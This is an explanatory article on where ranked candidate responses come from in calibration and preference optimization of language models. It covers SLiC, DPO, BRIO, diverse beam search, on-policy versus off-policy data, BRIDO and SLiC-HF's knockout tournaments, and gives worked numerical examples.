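# Where ranked candidates come from in calibration and preference optimization

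## Candidates, ranking losses and the difference between on-policy and off-policy data

A language model first learns to continue text and then learns from example responses to answer prompts. Many models go through a further stage in which they learn that some answers are better than others. Calibration and preference optimization are two overlapping families of methods for that stage. Both start with two or more candidates, which are complete responses to the same prompt. A labeller, which can be a person, a text-overlap metric, or another model that scores responses, ranks the candidates. The model is then adjusted so that the better candidate gains probability relative to the worse one.

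Training usually starts from an SFT model, which has undergone supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. These methods are common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant. The candidate responses that these methods rank can come from the policy itself, an earlier version of it, other models or people.

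### How a model scores a whole response

A language model works through a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of a response's token probabilities shrinks fast, so the literature uses natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A four-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 has probability 0.036 and log-probability −3.32. A response with log-probability −12 would be sampled about once in 163,000 draws. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer responses tend to score lower whatever their quality.

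Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a reference answer, and most datasets have only one reference answer per prompt. The objective doesn't compare other answers with each other. Suppose summary a is accurate, summary b contains an invented fact, and neither is the reference. Two models that give the reference the same probability get the same loss even if they rank a and b in opposite orders, so whatever ranking a model has comes from generalization.

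This diagnosis comes from *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022). The paper notes that if each prompt had many reference answers, their relative frequencies could calibrate the probabilities, but few datasets have that many. Yixin Liu and colleagues blame the same "one-point" target in their 2022 work on BRIO, a summarization method. Two signs of the problem were already known. Searching harder for high-probability outputs makes them worse past a certain point, and practitioners correct for length by hand. When Zhao and colleagues removed the length correction from fine-tuned summarization models, average ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, fell by 5.15%. Their calibrated models barely needed the correction, gaining 3.42% over the fine-tuned baseline with it and 3.31% without it.

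Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) samples several responses to each training prompt from the fine-tuned model, ranks them by similarity to the reference, and continues training the model so that its probabilities follow the ranking better.

### Getting responses out of the distribution

The probabilities fix how likely each response is, but a decoding method still has to pick some out.

Beam search looks for the most probable response. It keeps a fixed number of partial responses, extends each by one token, keeps the most probable extensions and repeats. The search is approximate because checking every possible response is infeasible, and the responses it returns often differ by only a few words. Diverse beam search splits the partial responses into groups and penalizes repetition between groups.

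Temperature sampling draws each token at random after sharpening or flattening the distribution. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are unchanged at temperature 1, but at 0.7 their probabilities become roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. Many recipes add a top-k limit, which restricts sampling to the k most probable tokens.

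Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from that set. With p = 0.8, two of the same three tokens remain, with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. Unlike top-k sampling, nucleus sampling can keep a different number of tokens at each position.

Sampling settings affect what "sampled from the model" means. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, drew 64 candidates per prompt at temperature 0.7 with a top-k of 40, then kept a subsample of 8. These settings sharpen and truncate the SFT model's distribution, so some responses that the unmodified model could write will never appear. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common temperature range for generating responses that a reward model will filter.

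### One pair, two losses

Write y+ for the better candidate and y− for the worse. The SLiC rank loss is

max(0, δ − log P(y+ | x) + log P(y− | x))

where δ is a margin. The loss is zero once the better candidate leads by at least δ. Zhao and colleagues tried it in 2022 against three alternatives, and it did best, with a 4.27% gain in average ROUGE against 3.47% to 3.63% for the others. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, moved from similarity scores to human preferences and used a margin of 1.0.

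Suppose the SFT model gives the better response a log-probability of −12 and the worse one −11. The order is wrong, since the worse response is about 2.7 times as probable. With δ = 1 the loss is 1 + 12 − 11 = 2, so the gap has to move by two units before the loss reaches zero. Raising the better response to −11 and lowering the worse to −12 would achieve this. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two, so it would also reach zero if they fell to −13 and −15, which makes both responses less probable. The full SLiC-HF loss therefore has a second term, −λ log P(y_ref | x), which keeps up the probability of a target response and holds the model near its starting point. This term may matter less than expected, since about 85% of the gain in the 2022 experiments remained without any such term.

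Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, bring in a reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the SFT model. Let π be the policy and π_ref the reference model, and write the change in a response's log-probability as

Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β Δ(y+) − β Δ(y−))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β comes from the objective behind the loss, where it sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

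At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.69. The −12 and −11 do not affect this loss. Every pair starts with the same loss, including pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Suppose training moves the log-probability of the better response to −11 and that of the worse response to −12. The changes are +1 and −1, so with β at 0.1 the DPO loss is about 0.60. The rank loss would be zero here and give no gradient, but the weight on the pair's gradient in DPO has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45. Earlier in training, at −11.8 and −11.2, the worse response is still more probable, yet the DPO loss has already dropped to 0.67. The rank loss depends on the order of the two responses under the current policy, while the DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the gap between them relative to the reference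 model.

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and SLiC as almost a support vector machine, a classifier that stops adjusting to examples once they clear a margin. They also built a hybrid that combines SLiC's hinge loss with DPO's reference model, so the shape of the loss and the use of a reference model can be chosen separately.

Neither formula has a term for where the pair came from. A model can compute a log-probability for any text, even text it would almost never generate, so these losses can be computed on responses written by other models or by people. If the pairs are fixed, the reference model's log-probabilities for them never change, and Lambert notes that computing them once in advance halves peak memory use.

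### Four separate choices

Phrases such as "the model's own data" often conflate four decisions: which model wrote the candidates, when it wrote them, how they were decoded, and who or what labelled them. Each can change without changing the others.

The 2023 SLiC-HF paper describes two versions of its method. In sample-and-rank, the SFT model generates eight responses per prompt and a model trained on human preferences ranks them. In direct training, calibration uses existing human comparisons of responses from several other models. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on agents that carry out research tasks, has its SFT model attempt each task several times, then pairs the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones. Dropping ties leaves about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced online AI feedback, which draws candidates throughout training. The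 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) says that the current model generates two responses at each iteration and another language model picks one.

| Set-up | Writer | When | Decoding | Labeller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLiC, Zhao and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | Once, before calibration | Beam search by default | Similarity to the reference answer |
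| SLiC-HF sample-and-rank, Zhao and colleagues | SFT model | Once, before calibration | Temperature 0.7, top-k 40 | Model trained on human preferences |
| SLiC-HF direct, Zhao and colleagues | Several other models | Before the project began | Inherited with the dataset | People |
| *OffSeeker* | SFT model | Once, before DPO | Several attempts per task | Evaluation score |
| Online AI feedback, Guo and colleagues | Current policy | Every iteration | Two sampled responses | Another language model |

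The second and third rows differ in the source of the responses, the decoding method and the labeller. If sample-and-rank performs better, the comparison alone cannot show whether the gain comes from using the SFT model's own responses or from the ranking model giving more useful labels than the old human comparisons did.

The loss is a fifth choice, also independent of the others. Online AI feedback works with the DPO loss or with SLiC's. Liu and colleagues combined each of three losses with each of three sources of pairs, so a reader can compare the sources under the same loss.

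### On-policy and online

A candidate is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it comes from another model, a person or a much older version of the policy. Whether training is offline or online is a separate distinction. Offline training uses a set of pairs fixed in advance, while online training generates and labels new pairs as it goes.

A toy example shows how on-policy and off-policy data differ. The task is to summarize a forum post by someone whose flatmate keeps taking their bicycle. Only four responses are possible, and the labeller ranks D best, then C, B and A. The probabilities are invented.

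| Response | SFT model | Policy later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: "Flatmate trouble, need advice." | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B: "Flatmate uses my bike." | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C: "Flatmate keeps taking my bike without asking." | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D: "Flatmate keeps taking my bike without asking; how do I raise it?" | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If we draw two responses at a time from the SFT model, label them and store the pairs, we might pair response A with B in 24% of draws and C with D in only 4%. These pairs are on-policy at the first training step, since the policy is still the SFT model. Later the policy produces C or D 80% of the time, but the stored set still has six A-B pairs for every C-D pair. New draws from the current policy would pair C with D 30% of the time and A with B 1.5% of the time. The stored pairs are now stale because the policy has changed, although their labels are still the same.

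That run is offline throughout, and strictly on-policy only at its first step. If another model had written the four responses, the run would have been off-policy from the start, which Guo and colleagues say is common for DPO-style datasets. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the same drift in real training, where the policy's samples move further from the fixed preference dataset as a run proceeds.

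Redrawing from the current policy at every step makes the toy run online and on-policy. If it redraws only every thousand steps, it is still online, but between draws it trains on pairs from an older version of the policy. Online data can be partly off-policy by design, as in the online setting of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), where each new pair has one response from the current policy and one from another sampling policy. Online training can also keep the same reference model. The online procedure in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) draws each round's candidates from the current policy but measures change against the original starting model in every update.

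The literature uses these terms more loosely than these definitions do, which matters when comparing papers. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning and reserves the term for methods that train on on-policy samples throughout. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning uses the strict sense, but work on preference tuning extends "on-policy" to anything generated by a version of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint before preference training. The stored bicycle pairs are not on-policy under *BPO*'s definition, but under the looser one they remain on-policy for the whole run, however far the policy moves.

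The term "online" is similarly ambiguous. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition and calls a method online if feedback arrives in real time, which includes reinforcement learning against a reward model. It also reports that some researchers call the same procedure offline when the reward model stays fixed, because a fixed model can't keep reflecting how people would judge the policy's new responses.

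## Diverse beam search and other decoding methods in calibration training

Training on a model's own responses requires choosing a decoding method to generate them. The summarization researchers who developed calibration in 2021 and 2022 mostly used diverse beam search, which they took from rerankers, systems in which one model writes a list of candidates and another picks the one to return. Nobody had shown that candidate lists that work well for reranking also work well for training. When Zhao and colleagues compared three decoding methods for training in 2022, diverse beam search came last by a small margin.

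### How diverse beam search builds its list

*Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary beam search can produce very similar results. In one example, four of a captioning model's top five captions for a photograph describe a bus stopped or parked at a bus stop. This happens when one partial response is much more probable than the others, because its extensions soon fill the beam.

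Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides the places in the beam into groups. At each position in the text, the search goes through the groups in order. Group 1 extends its partial responses as ordinary beam search would. Group 2 does the same, except that the search first subtracts a penalty from the score of any token that group 1 used at that position. For group 3, the penalty applies to tokens that group 1 or group 2 used there, and so on. The penalty never applies between partial responses in the same group. At the end, the search combines the finished responses from all the groups into one list.

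This example reuses the forum post about the flatmate and the bicycle, with invented probabilities and whole words as tokens. The summary can begin with "Flatmate" (probability 0.6), "My" (0.25) or "Someone" (0.15). The most likely next words are "takes" (0.5) and "uses" (0.4) after "Flatmate", and "bike" (0.6) and "flatmate" (0.4) after "My". For simplicity, the rest of each summary has probability 1 once the first two words are chosen.

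Plain beam search with two places keeps "Flatmate" and "My" after the first word. After the second word, "Flatmate takes" has probability 0.30, "Flatmate uses" has 0.24 and "My bike" has 0.15, so both places go to summaries that begin with "Flatmate". The final list is "Flatmate takes my bike" and "Flatmate uses my bike".

Now split the two places into two groups of one and set the penalty to 1. The scores for the first word are these:

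| First word | Log-probability | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flatmate | −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.51 |
| My | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Someone | −1.90 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

Group 1 starts with "Flatmate". That word is then penalized for group 2, which starts with "My" instead. After that, the two groups' top-scoring words differ at every position. The resulting list is "Flatmate takes my bike" and "My bike keeps vanishing". A summary with probability 0.15 has replaced one with probability 0.24, but the list now contains two different ideas.

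A penalty of 0.5 would be too small here. "Flatmate" would score −1.01 in group 2 and still win, so the penalty would only stop group 2 from repeating "takes", and the result would be the same two near-copies that plain beam search found. A very large penalty makes later groups avoid words that any good summary needs at that point.

The penalty also counts only identical tokens at the same position as matches. The search would therefore treat "My flatmate takes my bike" and "Flatmate takes my bike" as completely different, because the extra word shifts the rest by one position. Ippolito and colleagues note that the inventors tried other measures of difference, including overlapping phrases and similarity of meaning, and found that counting matching tokens worked best.

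In diverse beam search, a group can also hold more than one candidate. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) generated candidates in groups of eight for one news dataset and groups of one for another. Ordinary beam search runs inside each group, so a group of eight can still produce near-copies.

### Why rerankers wanted varied lists

SimCLS, a summarization system from 2021, is the reranker that the calibration papers cite most. It uses BART, a pretrained text-generation model fine-tuned on news summaries, to generate candidates with diverse beam search. A second model, based on RoBERTa, then scores each candidate and returns the highest-scoring one. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that SimCLS scored 46.67 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that pairs news articles with their bullet-point highlights. BART alone scored 44.29.

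A reranker only selects from a list of candidates, so the most it can improve the output is the difference in quality between the best candidate and the one the generator would have returned anyway. If the list holds ten versions of the same sentence, even a perfect reranker will barely improve the output.

Ippolito and colleagues measured this ceiling on 5,000 images, with ten generated captions per image. They scored captions with SPICE, which checks whether a caption mentions the same objects and relations as human-written captions. With plain beam search, the most probable caption averaged 0.193 and the best of the ten averaged 0.283, so a perfect reranker could have improved the score by almost half.

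Variety alone doesn't raise the score of the best candidate. Random sampling at temperature 1 gave far more varied captions, but the average caption was much worse and the best of ten fell to 0.247. A penalty on repeated tokens left the best-of-ten score at 0.282, practically the same as plain beam search. This is weak evidence against diverse beam search, because the penalty compares each partial response with those kept at the previous step, without the groups that diverse beam search uses. It also produced captions that were barely more varied than those from plain beam search. The highest best-of-ten score in the comparison, 0.288, came from generating 100 captions with a wide beam, clustering them by meaning and keeping ten from across the clusters.

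The argument for varied lists in reranking is sound, but a reranker needs candidates that are both good and varied, and these captioning results give no particular reason to prefer diverse beam search for generating them.

### BRIO

BRIO removed the second model. A generator such as BART could rank candidates itself if it assigned higher probabilities to better ones. Liu and colleagues first tested whether BART did this. For each article, they used ROUGE to pick the best and worst of BART's own candidates, then compared the probabilities BART assigned to them. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the best candidates averaged 53.99 ROUGE-1 and the worst averaged 33.48.

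To fix this, Liu and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 16 candidates for each training article with diverse beam search, and ordered them by ROUGE against the reference summary. They scored each candidate S by its log-probability, adjusted for length:

f(S) = log P(S | x) / |S|^α

where |S| is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Number the candidates from best to worst. For every pair in which candidate i ranks above candidate j, the contrastive loss adds

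max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i)λ)

Sixteen candidates give 120 such pairs. The loss has the same form as the SLiC rank loss, except that the margin grows with the distance between the two candidates in the ranking, from λ for neighbours to 15λ for the best and worst. On CNN/DailyMail the researchers set λ to 0.001 and α to 2. These margins are less tiny than they look because the scores are also small. A 60-token summary with log-probability −30 has a score of −30/60², or about −0.008.

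Training with the contrastive loss alone ruins the model's ability to generate summaries. The loss constrains only the total score of a whole summary, while generation depends on getting each next token right. BRIO therefore adds the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy on the reference summary. ROUGE-1 was 46.01 with a weight of 1 on the contrastive term, 47.78 with a weight of 100, and 46.83 with a weight of 1,000.

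The final model raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 47.78. It also ranked the best candidate above the worst in 79.63% of pairs. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the same method raised the ROUGE-1 of PEGASUS, another pretrained summarization model, from 47.46 to 49.07.

Liu and colleagues also trained BART with only the contrastive loss and used it to rerank the original BART's candidates. This reranker scored 47.28, higher than SimCLS but lower than the BRIO model that generates summaries directly. Training the generator on ranked candidates therefore worked slightly better than using a reranker to choose among them, and it removed the need for a second stage at inference.

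Calibration training changed how the model responds to a wider beam. When the beam width increased from 4 to 100, the original BART's score fell from 44.29 to 42.79, the usual decline with wider search, while the BRIO model's score rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

Generating 16 candidates for each of 287,000 articles takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues also tried the method on small samples. With 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, BART's score rose to 45.81, about 44% of the gain from the full dataset. On XSum, it took 1,000 articles to gain half a point.

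The trained BRIO model can still generate text, so it can produce new candidates for another round of training. Liu and colleagues did this once and called the result BRIO-Loop. It scored 48.01, 0.23 points more than the first-round model. This is a weak early hint that fresh candidates help, an idea that later multi-round methods took much further. The significance test compares BRIO-Loop with the original BART, so it doesn't show that the second round had a real effect. There is also no control model trained for longer on the old candidates, and widening the first-round model's beam gained 0.45 points without further training.

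All of these experiments used only diverse beam search to generate candidates. The authors say so in their conclusion and think other methods could probably do better.

### SLiC's comparison of decoding methods

Zhao and colleagues ran the missing comparison later the same year. Their SLiC recipe takes the fine-tuned checkpoint that best predicts the reference texts in a validation set and uses it to generate 15 candidates per training example. They measure each candidate's similarity to the reference by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts, matching spans of one, two, four and eight tokens. This avoids training directly on ROUGE, the metric they used for evaluation, although ranking by ROUGE worked about equally well. They then calibrate the model using the rank loss with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model's token probabilities.

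For the comparison, Zhao and colleagues used a PEGASUS model with about 500 million parameters and four summarization datasets: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit TIFU (personal stories from Reddit) and SAMSum (chat conversations). The table gives ROUGE-1 for each dataset. The last column gives the relative gain over the fine-tuned model in an average that also includes ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap in word pairs and in longer sequences.

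| Source of candidates | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Plain beam search | 46.50 | 47.82 | 31.04 | 54.66 | 3.70% |
| Nucleus sampling | 46.45 | 47.67 | 31.09 | 54.61 | 3.51% |
| Diverse beam search | 46.31 | 47.79 | 31.00 | 54.57 | 3.26% |

Any of the three methods is much better than no calibration, and the choice between them hardly matters. Their ROUGE-1 scores never differ by more than 0.19 points within a dataset. Zhao and colleagues call the differences small and say the best method depends on the dataset, but they recommend plain beam search for its average score.

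The ranking of decoding methods is even less reliable than it looks. The paper's appendix lists the settings for every experiment, and the plain beam search entry has the same decoding method, similarity score, loss, checkpoint rule and evaluation as two entries from other comparisons, one of similarity scores and one of checkpoint choices. Yet the three gains are 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%. The paper explains that shared hyperparameters stay constant within a comparison but can vary between comparisons, so something like a different learning rate may be responsible. These gains differ by up to 0.76 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst decoding methods is 0.44.

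The choice of loss may also have worked against diverse beam search. The paper's recommended recipe uses the rank loss, but this comparison used a reward loss, which raises the candidates' average similarity to the reference, weighting each candidate by its probability relative to the others on the list. A candidate with a log-probability 3 lower than another's gets about a twentieth of the other's weight, so the reward loss largely ignores the less probable responses that diverse beam search deliberately includes. The rank loss gives the same push to every pair that is still short of the margin, so the order of the decoding methods could be different under that loss.

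The evaluation also favoured plain beam search, because the calibrated models generated their final summaries with it. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues calibrated models on candidates from either beam search or nucleus sampling, then tested each model with both decoding methods. On CNN/DailyMail, with five candidates at evaluation time, the beam-calibrated model scored higher when both models used beam search (46.72 against 46.47 ROUGE-1), and the nucleus-calibrated model scored higher when both used nucleus sampling (45.58 against 45.35). XSum and SAMSum showed the same pattern, but on Reddit TIFU the nucleus-calibrated model scored higher with either decoding method.

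The differences are small, but they suggest training the model on the kind of responses it will have to choose between in use. This is close to the argument for on-policy data, with the decoding method counted as part of the policy.

### Why training and reranking could want different candidates

Zhao and colleagues note that their ranking of decoding methods is the opposite of the one found for rerankers, where more diverse decoding did better. They cite BRIO as one source of that finding, although BRIO used only diverse beam search and didn't compare it with other methods. They don't explain the reversal, but reranking and calibration use candidate lists differently, which may explain it.

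Adding an unusual candidate can help a reranker a lot and carries little risk. In the bicycle example, "Flatmate takes my bike" might score 40, "Flatmate uses my bike" 38 and "My bike keeps vanishing" 45. With the plain beam list, a reranker can return at best the summary that scores 40, but with the diverse list it can return the one that scores 45. If "My bike keeps vanishing" scored 20 instead, a good reranker would not select it, and only one place in the list would be wasted.

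The candidate list is used only for the training update, and afterward the model has to find its own answers. A pair is useful to the extent that it changes which answer the model returns. Suppose "uses" were a better verb than "takes". Plain beam search puts both in the same list, and a small update reverses their order and immediately changes the model's output. If "My bike keeps vanishing" is a bad summary, lowering its probability changes little, because the model would have returned something else anyway.

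Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, start from the same expectation, that there is little need to calibrate a model on summaries it was unlikely to write. But they also point out that ROUGE only roughly approximates human judgement, so a tiny difference in ROUGE between two almost identical summaries may mean nothing. A pair with a large gap in quality should give a clearer signal. Training would then need candidates that are probable but also clearly different in quality, and plain beam search is better at finding probable candidates than at finding different ones.

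### Which four candidates to keep

Adams and colleagues tested these ideas on three datasets of long documents: hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. The average input length ranges from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens across the datasets. At that length, only four candidates per document fit in their GPU's memory during training, so they had to choose which ones to use.

They used diverse beam search to build a pool of 20 candidates for each document, ten from PRIMERA and ten from LongT5, two models designed for long documents. They then trained PRIMERA many times with the same loss as BRIO, changing only the rule for picking four candidates from the pool. The labeller combined ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word representations. The table shows the gain in this combined score after calibration, in standard deviations of the fine-tuned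 model's scores.

| Four candidates chosen for | Hospital records | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest beam rank | 0.287 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.128 |
| Most varied wording | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.015 | 0.114 |
| Largest gaps in quality | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Least varied wording | 0.275 | −0.049 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
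| Smallest gaps in quality | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| Lowest beam rank | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.062 |

The results give both expectations some support. Candidates from the top of the beam worked about twice as well as candidates from the bottom, and sets with large gaps in quality worked better than sets with small ones. Across all selection rules, sets with larger gaps tended to give better models on every dataset, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.48. The average quality of the four candidates had no consistent relationship with the result, and on the biomedical papers the correlation was negative, at −0.51.

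Random choice did as well on average as picking for the largest gaps, and almost as well as picking for the most varied wording. Of the rules in the table, only taking the highest-ranked candidates did visibly better, and that lead came almost entirely from the hospital records. Random choice did better on the chemistry papers. The safest conclusion from the table is that sets with improbable candidates or candidates of nearly equal quality should be avoided, which a random draw from a varied pool mostly does.

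On the hospital records, calibration tended to work better when the model's own ranking of the four candidates already mostly agreed with the labeller's. The correlation was 0.52. This fits the idea that training should stay close to what the model already does, though it is odd if calibration mainly corrects wrong rankings. Adams and colleagues suggest that big corrections may push the model too far from what it learned in fine-tuning, but they leave the explanation open. They claim only to have found trends, since the rules change several things at once. For example, the highest-ranked candidates also tend to be better summaries.

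The gains were also modest in human evaluation. Trained chemists ranked abstracts that three models generated for 25 papers, with 1 as the best rank. For relevance, the model calibrated on random sets had an average rank of 1.85, compared with 2.04 for the fine-tuned model.

We can't tell from this study whether diverse beam search beats plain beam search, because every candidate in the pool came from diverse beam search. Adams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it might be better for long outputs, where there are many more possible summaries to explore than in Zhao and colleagues' short ones.

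### The model's own outputs

The work from 2022 and 2023 gives much stronger evidence for training on a model's own outputs than for any particular way of decoding them. BRIO improved summaries on all three of its news datasets. Zhao and colleagues applied SLiC with plain beam search to eight tasks, including question answering, question generation and turning structured data into text. It improved on the fine-tuned model in every task. With their two-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-1 rose by 3.66 points on CNN/DailyMail but by only 0.20 on XSum.

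CNN/DailyMail provides an example of why a model's own outputs are useful as candidates. Some of the dataset's reference summaries contain the words "click here", left over from links on the newspaper's website. BART learned to produce the phrase and included it in 96 of its test summaries. After BRIO training, it never did. Liu and colleagues think this is because candidates containing the phrase rarely got a high ROUGE score, so the contrastive loss made the model less likely to generate them. If the candidates had come from a model that didn't produce the phrase, the loss would have had no examples of it to penalize.

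Neither BRIO nor SLiC shows that a model's own outputs are better candidates than those from another source, because neither trained a second model on other candidates for comparison. Some results suggest that the source isn't all that matters. Liu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and ROUGE on 16 candidates written by PEGASUS, which had no part in the training on CNN/DailyMail. The correlation rose from 0.12 for BART to 0.28 for BRIO. Since a model can apply what it learned from its own candidates to another model's, it might also learn to rank its own candidates by training on another model's. Adams and colleagues improved PRIMERA with a pool in which half of the candidates came from LongT5, the weaker summarizer. But none of their selection rules separated the candidates by source model, so it is impossible to tell whether the LongT5 half helped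 or hurt.

There is little evidence for choosing diverse beam search in particular. It made sense for rerankers, and BRIO carried it over to training without testing an alternative. It came last in the one direct comparison, but by a margin too small to mean much. The Google group switched from beam search to temperature sampling a year later, in SLiC-HF.

### BRIDO and the use of agreement between candidates

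Diverse beam search stayed in use where a method specifically needed varied candidates. Lee and colleagues built BRIDO on top of BRIO to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in a summary that the article doesn't support. They noticed that the reference summaries contributed to the problem. The bullet points in CNN/DailyMail were written to accompany an article and often contain facts that the article leaves out, so a labeller that rewards similarity to them can also reward hallucination.

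BRIDO changes how candidates are labelled, scoring each one by its average ROUGE overlap with the others on the list, on the theory that an invented detail will usually appear in only a few of them. The most successful version gave equal weight to this agreement score and the old comparison with the reference, and used 32 candidates per article.

A list of near-copies would be a serious problem for this method. If 30 of 32 candidates are variations on one sentence containing an invented name, the invented name wins the vote. But too strong a penalty would lower the quality of the candidates and make their agreement less informative. Lee and colleagues therefore expected the method to be sensitive to the size of the penalty, but it was not. When they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 10 on CNN/DailyMail, the rating for factual consistency stayed between 4.51 and 4.58 on a scale of 1 to 5.

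With the best settings, that rating rose from BRIO's 3.68 to 3.91 on XSum, and from BRIO's 4.45 to 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 fell by 1 to 1.5 points, as expected from a method that gives less weight to the reference. The ratings came from GPT-4, and Lee and colleagues left human evaluation for future work.

The experiment also differs from the paper's argument for voting, in which several models each guess a missing fact, so the right answers agree and the wrong ones scatter. All 32 candidates in the experiment came from one model, and a model that has learned something false can repeat it in every group, whatever the penalty. To get closer to the argument, Lee and colleagues write, one could drop diverse beam search and use the outputs of several different models as the candidates, if enough capable models were available.

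## Sample-and-rank with human feedback in SLiC-HF and RRHF

BRIO and the 2022 version of SLiC rank candidates by similarity to a reference answer, so a summary that improves on the reference can score worse for being different. In 2023, Google's SLiC-HF and Alibaba's RRHF replaced similarity with human preferences. RRHF ranks responses from several sources together.

### Who wrote the human-labelled pairs

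Both versions of SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank and direct training, depend on human judgements that OpenAI had already collected. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. They hired labellers to read a post with two summaries and pick the better one, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) reports that the comparisons cover 21,111 posts and 81 policies.

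Zhao and colleagues describe the pairs as the output of multiple models, which is only partly right. The counts in the OpenAI paper's appendix add up to about 64,700 pairs. About 28,200 of them include the summary the Reddit user wrote, and about 14,700 include a summary from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing sources and used what seemed best at the time. The pairs used for Google's model were therefore a mixture of text by people, by ordinary SFT models and by models with much more training.

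### From eight samples to seven pairs

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on about 117,000 posts and their reference summaries. For sample-and-rank, they sampled eight summaries of each post from the resulting SFT model.

The labeller, trained on the human comparisons, is a much larger T5 model with 11 billion parameters, because smaller ones did not train reliably. Zhao and colleagues made two versions. The pointwise reward model reads a post with one summary, and the probability it gives to the word "Good" is the summary's score. The pairwise ranking model reads a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". On held-out comparisons, the ranking model agreed with the human choice 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. Both figures are close to the rate of human agreement, since the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on only about 73%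 of the comparisons they checked.

The reward model scores each summary individually, so pairs can be drawn from the scored list. The ranking model can only compare two summaries at a time, so Zhao and colleagues ran a knockout tournament. Each match eliminates one candidate and yields one training pair, so m candidates produce m − 1 pairs.

The bicycle summaries from earlier illustrate this with four candidates. D is the best, followed by C, B and A, but the SFT model ranks them in reverse, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 respectively. Suppose the draw pairs A with B and C with D, and the ranking model makes no mistakes. The last column gives each pair's rank loss at the start of calibration, using SLiC-HF's margin of 1.

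| Match | Chosen | Rejected | Rank loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | B | A | 1.29 |
| C against D | D | C | 1.69 |
| Final, B against D | D | B | 2.10 |

Until a pair reaches the margin, the loss pushes the chosen summary's log-probability up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts. D gets two pushes up. B gets one in each direction, and they cancel out. A and C each get one push down, so C, the second-best summary, is treated the same as A, the worst, only because C was paired with D in the first round. If the draw had paired A with C and B with D, C would have reached the final and B would have received only a push down.

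A tournament among eight candidates produces seven of the 28 possible pairs. The winner appears in three of them, while the four candidates that lose their first match appear only once, as rejected. The ranking model also makes mistakes. If it had a 73% chance of picking the better summary in each match, the best of the eight would win the tournament 39% of the time, although most pairs would still be in the right order.

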